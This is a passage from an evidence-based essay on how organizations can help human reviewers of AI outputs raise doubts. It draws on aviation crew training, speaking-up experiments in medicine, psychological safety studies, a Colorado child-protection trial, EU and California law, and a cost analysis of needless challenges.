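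Airline accidents are too rare to show whether the training works. The NTSB's 37 cases occurred over 13 years, or fewer than three a year. If a new kind of training halved that rate, researchers comparing equal periods before and after would need about 17 years of each for an 80% chance of detecting the change. By then airlines would also have better aircraft and instruments, and researchers couldn't tell which improvement had saved lives.

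GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that pilots' performance contributed to about 30% of 169 accidents involving major US airlines from 1983 through 1995. In about 15 of those accidents, the pilots had not correctly applied the principles of crew resource management (CRM). This shows that crews still had something to learn, but it doesn't show that training could have taught it to them.

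Fixed procedures have a different weakness, which is that people skip them. Errors made while taxiing contributed to eight of the ten takeoff accidents that the NTSB studied. In six of those eight, the crew had not started a checklist or completed it properly, and two of the six crews tried to take off without extending the flaps.

Airlines also require pilots to abandon a landing if their speed or rate of descent is outside set limits at certain heights, such as 500 feet above the ground. In several of the accidents, captains continued the landing anyway, even though the limits gave copilots a clear reason to object. Dismukes and Berman (2010) observed crews on ordinary airline flights for *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* and found that they also departed from checklist and monitoring procedures.

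### Experiments in simulated operations

Hospitals took the two-challenge rule from aviation. Under the rule, a doctor or nurse who has a concern states it, then states it again if the answer is missing or inadequate. If the second answer is no better, they must take further action, such as calling another senior doctor.

A rule that everyone must repeat an unanswered concern could make persistence less awkward, because seniors would infer little about a junior doctor who repeats hers. But the rule doesn't help someone who never raises a concern, or who accepts a weak answer because it sounds adequate.

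In 2009, May Pian-Smith and colleagues reported testing the rule with anesthesia trainees. The trainees first took part in a simulated operation that gave them reasons to challenge senior staff. Instructors then discussed it with them, taught them the rule and ran a second simulation, in which the trainees challenged senior doctors more often and more effectively. However, by then they had practiced once and knew what the instructors were looking for.

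*Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer et al., 2016) describes a stricter test with 71 fully qualified anesthesiologists from five Boston institutions. Between 2008 and 2011, all of them attended a 50-minute workshop on speaking up. They were randomly assigned to take it before or after a simulated operation containing three events that called for a challenge, one each involving a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anesthesiologist. The 35 who took the workshop first did not speak up significantly more than the other 36 in any of the three events.

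The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. If half of the untrained anesthesiologists spoke up, about 80% of the trained ones would have had to speak up for the researchers to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A very large change in behavior should still have shown up in the results.

The reasons the anesthesiologists gave help explain the result. The five obstacles they mentioned most often included fear of repercussions, respect for the other person's experience, and uncertainty about whether there was a problem. Assertiveness training does little for someone who isn't sure there is a problem. A second opinion was one of the most common aids to speaking up, perhaps because it reduces that uncertainty.

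Familiarity with the other person appeared on both lists, so a company should not assume that a close team will be a frank one.

The content of the training may matter too. *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) compared two groups of anesthesia residents in a simulated emergency. Residents who had learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor's decision did better than those who had only general teamwork training. They were trainees, like Pian-Smith's participants, whereas Raemer's were established specialists. Trainees may adopt new habits more easily, or they may be more used to doing what an instructor has just taught them.

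One experiment tested climate more directly. In *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* by Sydor, Bould and Naik (2013), a supervisor ordered anesthesia trainees to give blood to a patient who had refused all transfusions for religious reasons. Most trainees obeyed, and most did not question the order even when the researchers set up a team without a strict hierarchy.

Seeing what is wrong with such an order doesn't take rare expertise, so the trainees probably noticed the problem and stayed silent anyway. But a few minutes of friendliness in a simulation can't undo what people have learned about contradicting a supervisor over years of medical training, so the experiment provides little evidence about teams that have been open for a long time.

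People can't always explain why they kept quiet. The Human Diver's *Authority gradient*, an article on diving safety, quotes a simulation study in which researchers asked medical staff why they had not challenged a senior doctor. Thirty-seven percent had no answer, and only 12% mentioned the doctor's authority. In 35% of the situations, people had seen a conflict between the plan and what they knew but decided not to raise it. A company that asks its reviewers why they kept quiet may therefore get few useful answers, even from honest people.

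Some people seem to speak up on some occasions and stay silent on others. *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate* reports a survey of healthcare trainees in Colombia, Mexico and Spain, 771 of whom had worked in clinical settings. In the previous month, 68.9% had stopped a colleague from making an error and more than a third had stayed silent in a risky situation, so some must have done both. Trainees who found their surroundings more encouraging were more likely to speak up, although those who speak up easily may also find more encouragement.

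A 2020 systematic review by Róisín O'Donovan and Eilish McAuliffe found mixed results from attempts to improve psychological safety and speaking up among healthcare staff. *‘If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up’*, a 2026 paper, notes that it remains hard to get people in healthcare to speak up, despite communication training, reporting systems and set routes for escalating concerns.

### What a good climate does

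A brief intervention may be too weak to show the effects of a lasting climate. Most research on climate concerns psychological safety, a team's belief that speaking up is safe. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) studied 51 teams at an American office furniture company, including teams that built chairs, sold them and designed new products.

The 427 team members who responded rated seven statements on a scale from very inaccurate to very accurate. The statements included "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you" and "It is difficult to ask other members of this team for help." Edmondson checked that people in the same team gave similar answers, then averaged their answers to get a team score.

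She compared the scores with what she called learning behavior, such as looking for new information, testing assumptions aloud and inviting outsiders' views. The correlation was 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is probably too high, because the same people rated both and one of the safety statements is itself about asking for help. Outside managers who received the teams' work also rated the teams. Psychological safety correlated at 0.60 with the managers' ratings of learning and at 0.47 with their ratings of performance.

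Once Edmondson took learning behavior into account, psychological safety no longer clearly predicted performance. This suggests that feeling safe improves a team's work only if people use that safety to ask questions and admit mistakes, so a pleasant atmosphere should do little for a review team in which nobody asks questions.

Edmondson's interviews describe a team that stained furniture and had once responded to complaints about drips by looking for faults in the complainers' work. Under a new structure and leader, its members thanked people for pointing out drips and removed them. When they were unsure about a part, they sometimes asked outsiders to look at it without saying what worried them. A programmer could likewise ask a colleague to read the resending function before she mentions double charges or shows him the agent's explanation.

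The correlations don't establish that psychological safety made people ask questions. Psychological safety may equally grow when people ask and nobody punishes them, and Edmondson thought the two probably reinforce each other. A capable manager could also produce both. Edmondson surveyed everyone at about the same time, so she could not see which came first, and all the teams worked for one company. She expected learning behavior to matter less in tightly constrained work, such as on a machine-paced assembly line. Data raters who are timed on every task may be more like assembly-line workers than like a design team.

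An experiment can deal with some of these problems. *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) reports one with about 1,000 teams at the drug company Novartis and its Sandoz division. For six weeks in 2021, the company encouraged some managers to hold regular one-to-one meetings about what mattered to each employee as a person, and others to use such meetings to remove obstacles to people's work. A third group of managers received no such advice.

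Psychological safety rose by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale in teams whose managers received the advice about personal needs, compared with teams whose managers received none. Teams with the lowest starting scores gained 4.4 points. The advice about obstacles had no clear effect overall, but it raised scores by 3.0 points in teams with middling starting scores. Even small gains are encouraging, since the company sent only emails and a one-page guide, which managers could ignore.

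The experiment measured psychological safety by whether employees agreed that their team valued different perspectives and that they felt safe sharing feedback with colleagues, so it doesn't show that anyone asked more questions. In a separate survey about the company as a whole, the advice had no detectable effect on whether people said they felt free to speak their minds without fear of negative consequences. That estimate was too imprecise to rule out a gain of 1.8 points there too. The main analysis covers only the teams with enough survey responses, about half of the total. In a 2025 revision, Castro and colleagues still report that attention to personal needs raised psychological safety.

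### From crews to people who review alone

Pilots look at the same instruments, so if a copilot says the plane is too fast, the captain can check in a second. When a programmer takes a worry about the agent's 400 lines to a colleague, he hasn't read them, so she has to explain what the function does before he can understand her worry. This takes time, and she may reveal other things she hasn't understood.

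A copilot also shares the consequences of silence because he is on the plane if it crashes, whereas a double charge may barely affect the programmer. At least one copilot still failed to press a concern about running out of fuel, so reminding reviewers how much their work matters probably won't be enough to get them to speak up.

A plane keeps flying unless someone acts, but the payment change stays out of use until the programmer approves it, so she can stop it without taking control from anyone. That makes the last step of a graded challenge much easier for her, provided that her manager will accept a delay. A data rater has no such power if the next answer appears whatever she decides.

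The number of decisions is a bigger obstacle. A crew makes a few critical decisions during a landing, so repeating a concern takes little time. If a rater checks 200 answers a day and doubts 30 of them, the two-challenge rule might require her to raise 60 challenges, and whoever answered them would soon stop reading carefully. A company would have to limit the rule to outputs that could do serious harm, such as changes that move money.

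The rule also needs changing when the first challenge goes to an AI. A copilot has reason to go further when the captain twice fails to answer a concern, but an AI agent will almost always answer, and its second reassurance may be as fluent and wrong as its first. The team would have to decide in advance what counts as an adequate answer. For the payment change, it could be a test that sends the same payment twice and shows that the bank charges the customer only once. If the agent can't produce such a test after two requests, the programmer takes the question to the payments team.

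Practice should transfer more easily, and a company doesn't need a flight simulator for it. It could give a programmer a code change with a known fault and have her raise the fault with a senior colleague, who at first dismisses her concern. Judging by the medical experiments, she should rehearse specific sentences, and one session is unlikely to be enough.

Companies could also compare the effects of climate and procedure directly, which airlines never could by counting crashes, because errors in AI outputs are far more common than air accidents and a large company has many review teams. It could have some managers hold one-to-one meetings like those at Novartis, give other teams a two-challenge rule, give a third group both and leave a fourth unchanged. If procedures help only where people feel safe enough to make the first challenge, the increase in planted errors caught should be larger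 with both than the increases from the meetings alone and the rule alone added together.

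## Ways to organize AI review so that questions are routine

Training prepares reviewers to speak up despite their reluctance. A company can also organize the review so that reviewers are less reluctant or notice more problems. No single design addresses every cause of silence. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that tested something else, so applying it to AI review is an inference.

### Helping reviewers notice more

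In one design, the reviewer reads the case and records her judgment in a line or two before she sees the AI's output. Having written down her own answer, she can hardly miss it when the AI's differs. If it does, she can't approve the output until she has asked about the difference or noted what changed her mind. For example, if a case officer has written "qualifies for housing support" and the AI would turn the family down, she can ask specifically which rule the family fails.

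The programmer can't write 400 lines of her own for comparison, but before opening the change she could list what must never happen, such as a customer paying twice, and then look for the code that prevents each one. That would help her notice a missing safeguard, which she is unlikely to do just by reading the lines that are there.

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatology physicians answered before seeing the AI's answer, and they kept their right answer in 31 of the 48 cases where the AI was wrong. No group saw the AI's answer first, so we can't tell how much the order helped. Answering first may also reduce legal risk, since mock jurors were more lenient toward a radiologist who had first read the scan without the AI's result.

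People can also stick to a first answer too often, as Almog's annotators did even when nobody could see how much they relied on the AI. A reviewer's manager should therefore not see how often she changes her mind. Time is a larger problem, because three extra minutes on each of a rater's 200 daily answers would add ten hours to her day. A firm could therefore do this only for its riskiest outputs or for a random tenth of all answers, which would add one hour.

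Telling reviewers how often the AI is wrong takes less of their time. Specialists thoroughly check a sample of past outputs, calculate an error rate for each type of work, and display it beside each new output. Separate rates matter because an overall rate can hide a problem with one type of work. Suppose 10 of the last 1,000 changes were flawed, and four of those were among only 50 payment changes. The overall rate of 1% would wrongly reassure a programmer reviewing payment code, where the rate is 8%.

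Knowing the AI's error rate doesn't guarantee good judgment, since those annotators knew how accurate the AI was and still judged poorly. But it could correct misplaced trust. Error rates may also protect a reviewer from blame later, because mock jurors were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate. The company would have to measure the rates again whenever it changed the model.

Planted errors can train reviewers as well as test them. The company adds a realistic mistake to some sound outputs and mixes them into the ordinary work. As soon as the reviewer decides, the system shows her that the output was a test and what the mistake was, and blocks the output from going any further. Immediate feedback, combined with pay, helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject more wrong answers. A company can rarely give immediate feedback on real outputs, but it can on planted errors because it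 already knows what they are.

The planted errors have to be of the kind that reviewers miss, because practice on errors they already catch, such as swapped digits, would teach them little. For payment code, the company could take a sound function and remove the check for repeated payments. If it planted four errors among a rater's 200 daily answers, she would spend about 2% of her time on them, and somebody would have to write them. The company should tell reviewers beforehand that it plants errors. Otherwise they may feel that it is trying to catch them out, and the tests could add to their fear of looking incompetent.

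### Making a question unremarkable

Some raters notice that they can't judge an output but have no acceptable way to say so. An "I cannot judge this" option gives them one. The rater selects it, marks the passage and says what knowledge she lacks. Her timer stops, her pay continues, and the case goes to someone who has that knowledge. She later receives the answer with a short explanation, which may help her judge the next such case herself.

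When a rater can't judge an answer, it has to reach an expert. If she can only skip it, an option Google withdrew from its raters, it goes to another rater who may know no more than she does. Experts are expensive, but each can serve several raters. If a rater sends on 10 of her 200 daily answers and each takes an expert six minutes, one expert working eight hours can serve eight raters.

Many people who should use the option won't, judging by how rarely participants with an AI declined to answer the film questions. Asking raters whether they know the subject before showing them the AI's answer would probably help, because a fluent answer can make them feel that they do.

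A rater may also worry about what a referral implies about her. In the Indian villages, people asked more freely when their need could be attributed to chance. A company could apply this by sending experts a random selection of cases along with the referred ones, without saying which are which. Experts could then infer little about a rater from receiving one of her cases.

Another way to remove the stigma is to require everyone to ask a question. Before approving a change, every reviewer must fill in a field that reads "What are you least sure about, and what would settle it?" The programmer writes that she can't see what stops a second charge. Her colleagues learn little about her ability from this, because every reviewer has to write something and the senior engineer has entered a doubt too. New staff also see that experienced people have doubts, which should weaken the impression that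 everyone else understands the code.

This design also reduces the difference in effort between approving and objecting. In many review systems, an objection needs a written comment and an approval needs only one click. The extra typing was enough to make people flag fewer figures in the emissions tables. If approval also requires a sentence, a tired reviewer has less reason to prefer approving.

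Reviewers who must fill in a field about their doubts before approving an AI output may write "nothing" or paste the same sentence every time. If the field takes two minutes, 1,000 approvals add about 33 hours of work. A company could require the field only for changes that move money or affect someone's health, and have a colleague respond to the doubts. If nobody reads the entries, reviewers will soon notice and stop thinking about what they write.

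Asking privately helps people who are afraid of a particular audience. The programmer sends her question to an adviser on the payments team who has no say in her appraisal. He answers her, then posts the question and answer for the whole team without her name. If every question stayed private, people might think nobody else had any. In a small team, people may still guess who asked. If she is ashamed because this adviser already thinks little of her, privacy won't help, but being able to choose a different adviser might.

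Neither private channels nor required questions give a rater more time, so her timer should also stop while she waits for an answer.

### Discussing the recommendation as a team

Child protection offers the best field evidence on a team procedure. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial in a large Colorado county covering 4,681 children reported by callers as possible victims of abuse or neglect. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. They could visit only about 30% of the families.

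A team first heard the full report of the call read aloud. For a randomly chosen group of families, one worker, usually the supervisor, then looked up an algorithm's prediction, scored from 1 to 20, of how likely each child was to enter foster care within two years. The team talked until everyone agreed on a decision, while one member took notes in a shared document.

The algorithm's score mainly reflected the family's past contact with child protection. It left out the new allegation, which the workers knew about. Before the trial, managers had taught workers this with examples. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, for instance, would get a low score even though state law required an investigation. Workers were free to ignore the score, but their notes mention it in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

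Where teams had the score, children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (p = 0.07). A combined measure of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). The teams got better at telling which families needed a visit, without investigating more families overall or investigating high-scoring families more often. Among top-scoring children whom teams decided not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams didn't have the score and about 0.1 above when they did.

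The notes suggest how this happened. Teams with the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words that distinguish new events from old ones. The score seems to have saved them the work of piecing together the family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. This suggests that a summary of AI work can encourage reviewers to ask questions if they know what it leaves out. The programmer might look harder at the agent's summary if it stated that the agent had not tested the code against the bank's system.

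About half of the notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear", and almost all of the improvement came from those cases. The score didn't change how often teams recorded doubts. The doubts may simply mark the difficult cases, where help was most useful, so this result doesn't establish that stating a doubt improved the decisions. The notes do show that experienced professionals will routinely record uncertainty when doing so is a normal part of the job.

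The trial can't show that discussion itself helped, because the teams without the score met in the same way. Grimon and Mills found signs that larger teams used the score more fairly, but the trial did not randomize team size. The notes also don't show whether junior workers kept quiet or gave way to domineering colleagues, as one GlobalLogic worker said happened when raters met. A company that copies the Colorado meetings could reduce this risk by having everyone write down a view before the discussion and letting the newest member speak first.

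The tool cost about $280,000 over two years and $15,000 a year to maintain after that. Meetings are the greater expense for most companies. A quarter of the discussions lasted at least 15 minutes, which for a team of five is more than an hour of work on one family. A company could not discuss every output this way, but it could meet weekly about the few on which its reviewers disagreed most.

### Changing what people expect of each other

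All of these designs will work better if reviewers believe that asking is normal. Norms can also make people regret a choice. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked 245 people in the United Kingdom to imagine being new at a consulting firm. Participants read that they had prepared a report with help from either an AI tool or a senior analyst, that their manager or colleagues usually did the same or the opposite, and that the client then complained about the report.

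Going against the usual practice raised regret by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, while using the AI instead of the analyst raised it by 0.89. The averages for each group are more informative than these differences.

| What the new employee did | Colleagues or manager usually asked the analyst | Colleagues or manager usually used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the analyst | 3.13 (colleagues), 3.28 (manager) | 3.10 (colleagues), 3.42 (manager) |
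| Used the AI | 4.33 (colleagues), 4.30 (manager) | 3.82 (colleagues), 4.01 (manager) |

Participants who imagined asking the analyst regretted it about equally whether or not asking the analyst was the norm. Those who imagined using the AI regretted it more when everyone else asked a person. This is mildly reassuring for a reviewer whose team normally asks the AI first, because it suggests that she won't much regret asking a colleague instead. But participants rated regret after a failure, not embarrassment before asking, and they imagined getting help with their own work rather than reviewing the AI's.

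It made no clear difference whether the manager or the colleagues set the example, so a company could start with either. Some participants who had broken with custom by asking the analyst blamed the analyst for the poor report. Reviewers may likewise find some comfort in consulting an expert, since they can then share the responsibility.

People can also be wrong about what the norm is. Ronak Jain and Vatsal Khandelwal studied low-income workers in Delhi who rarely talked to each other about money or mental health (*Silent networks*, 2024). Most underestimated how many people in their community were willing to talk about these subjects. The workers had lived in their neighborhoods for 20 years on average, and those who had lived there longer were no better informed. Khandelwal describes the research in the Mercatus Center's *Vatsal Khandelwal on Pessimistic Belief Correction and its Impact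 on Well-Being*.

Jain and Khandelwal told a randomly chosen group how many people were actually willing. This made them 15 percentage points more likely to sign up for a savings group with others in the community, and some would pay to set up ways of talking to each other. Khandelwal thinks the information mainly reduced their fear of disapproval and shame. In a later experiment, participants predicted who would ask whom for advice. Their predictions didn't depend on whether the adviser had job contacts, so fear of losing future work was apparently not the main obstacle.

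A company could do something similar in an afternoon. It would anonymously ask reviewers whether they would think less of a colleague who asked what a function does, and to guess what percentage of their colleagues would. If 10% would but the average guess is 50%, publishing both figures should encourage questions. If 60% would, publishing that figure would do harm, and the company would first need to change how people treat questions.

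The improvement may not last. Jain and Khandelwal's model, in which people keep revising their beliefs as they watch others, predicts that their intervention will have no long-term effect. Reviewers who read an encouraging figure and then see no questions for a month would probably return to their old beliefs. The announcement should therefore come with something that keeps questions visible, such as the required field or the adviser's posted answers.

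The Delhi workers who received the information also became less interested in formal help, such as telephone helplines. If reviewers react the same way, a team whose members start to ask each other more may escalate less to the specialists. For payment code, the harm from fewer escalations would outweigh the benefit of reviewers asking each other more.

Seth and Edmondson (2026), in *How to Foster Psychological Safety When AI Erodes Trust on Your Team*, recommend that leaders treat the introduction of AI as something for the team to learn together, show curiosity, and admit their own mistakes. They argue that an AI's errors can make people doubt their own judgment as well as the AI's. This is advice rather than a trial result, but it fits the research on students who stay silent because everyone else looks calm, and it takes little effort to follow. A senior engineer could begin by posting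 a question about something she doesn't understand.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies that supply such a system to enable the people overseeing it to understand what it can and can't do, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

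None of these rules apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the law's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Annex III includes decisions about public benefits, so the case officer who doubts the AI's finding on housing support would probably gain these rights, but the programmer at the online shop probably would not.

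Article 14 deals most directly with failure to notice, but the trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that awareness is a weak remedy. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on suppliers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A case officer could have full authority to reverse the AI's decision but have a manager who complains each time she does. The word "support" in Article 26 might cover giving her someone to ask, although this isn't explicit in the passage.

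For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

California came closer to protecting people who override AI, but on 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed only one of two bills on clinicians' judgment. He vetoed AB 2575 and signed AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. AB 1979 requires hospitals and clinics to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals keep their independent judgment when an AI informs a patient's care, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*.

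The vetoed bill would have protected clinicians who used that judgment. Its April version barred employers from retaliating against a worker solely for overriding the AI or relying on it, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). Newsom objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026).

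Hospitals had a different objection. A coalition letter published by the California Hospital Association warned that workers could override the AI without review or supervision, and that patients could suffer. Liz Ortega, who wrote the bill, told Capitol Weekly that nurses and other providers would still have to follow the standard of care.

Both sides were arguing about overrides. A law that protected staff who ask questions would avoid much of the difficulty, because a nurse who asks for a second opinion has not changed the patient's treatment, and nobody needs to decide whether she was clinically right to ask. Hospitals could also promise this protection themselves, in a labor agreement or staff policy.

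### What needless challenges cost

If these designs work, reviewers will also challenge more outputs that have nothing wrong with them. Suppose 50 of an AI's 1,000 outputs are flawed, and reviewers challenge 60% of those and 10% of the 950 sound ones. They would make 30 useful challenges and 95 needless ones. The table compares this with two other invented cases.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Flawed outputs | Useful challenges | Needless challenges | Needless for each useful one |
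|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 30 | 95 | about 3 |
| Bolder reviewers, who challenge 80% of flawed and 20% of sound outputs | 50 | 40 | 190 | about 5 |
| A better AI with only 0.5% flawed, and the original reviewers | 5 | 3 | about 100 | about 33 |

If each challenge takes 20 minutes of people's time, challenges in the starting case take about 42 hours, 32 of them on sound outputs. The bolder reviewers catch ten more flaws but spend 35 more hours, or three and a half hours for each extra flaw. That is worthwhile for a $50,000 double charge but not for a clumsy error message. A company should therefore encourage boldness only about outputs that could do serious harm.

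The last row of the table is more worrying in the long run. If the AI is better and reviewers behave as before, almost all of their questions turn out to be unnecessary. Reviewers may reasonably conclude that asking is pointless, and the colleagues who answer them may lose patience.

The best response to needless challenges is to make them quick instead of trying to prevent them. Suppose every challenge starts with a four-minute question, and only those that expose a real problem go on to the full 20 minutes. The total falls from 42 hours to about 18. This assumes the short answers are always right. If wrong answers reassured the reviewer about six of the 30 flawed outputs, the company would save about 25 hours but let six more flaws through. A short answer should therefore point to something the reviewer can check, such as a line of code or a test result, as in the version of the two-challenge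 rule for AI agents. Whoever answers can also add the explanation to the code so the next reviewer doesn't need to ask.

Questions also do less harm than overrides when an output is sound, because they leave it unchanged. If reviewers instead replaced all 95 sound outputs with their own versions and made mistakes in 5% of those versions, they would introduce about five new flaws.

For the same reasons, managers should not set targets for overrides or any other challenges. In the starting case, reviewers challenge 125 outputs in 1,000. A reviewer who picked 125 at random would find only about six flaws but would look just as vigilant. A perfect reviewer would challenge 50, and only five once the AI had improved, so a manager who watched the count would think the reviewer had stopped paying attention. Reviewers can also meet a target for few challenges by approving everything.

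People respond to what a manager can see, even without a target. The workers in Almog's study did, and reassurance made no clear difference to them. Taking each reviewer's acceptance and override rates off the manager's dashboard is probably more effective than telling reviewers not to worry about those rates.

The manager could instead see how many planted errors reviewers caught and how many sound outputs they wrongly rejected. Showing how long questions wait for an answer would also be useful, since that reflects the performance of the people answering, not the people asking.

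However, identifying a careless reviewer with planted errors takes time. Out of 20 planted errors, a reviewer who usually catches 80% would find about 16 and one who usually catches 60% would find about 12, but chance could easily produce that gap. To have an 80% chance of telling the two apart, the company would need to give each about 80 planted errors. A rater who sees four a day would reach 80 in a month. A programmer who reviews five changes a day, with one in 50 of them planted, would need more than three years, so the company could use planted errors to judge only whole teams of programmers.
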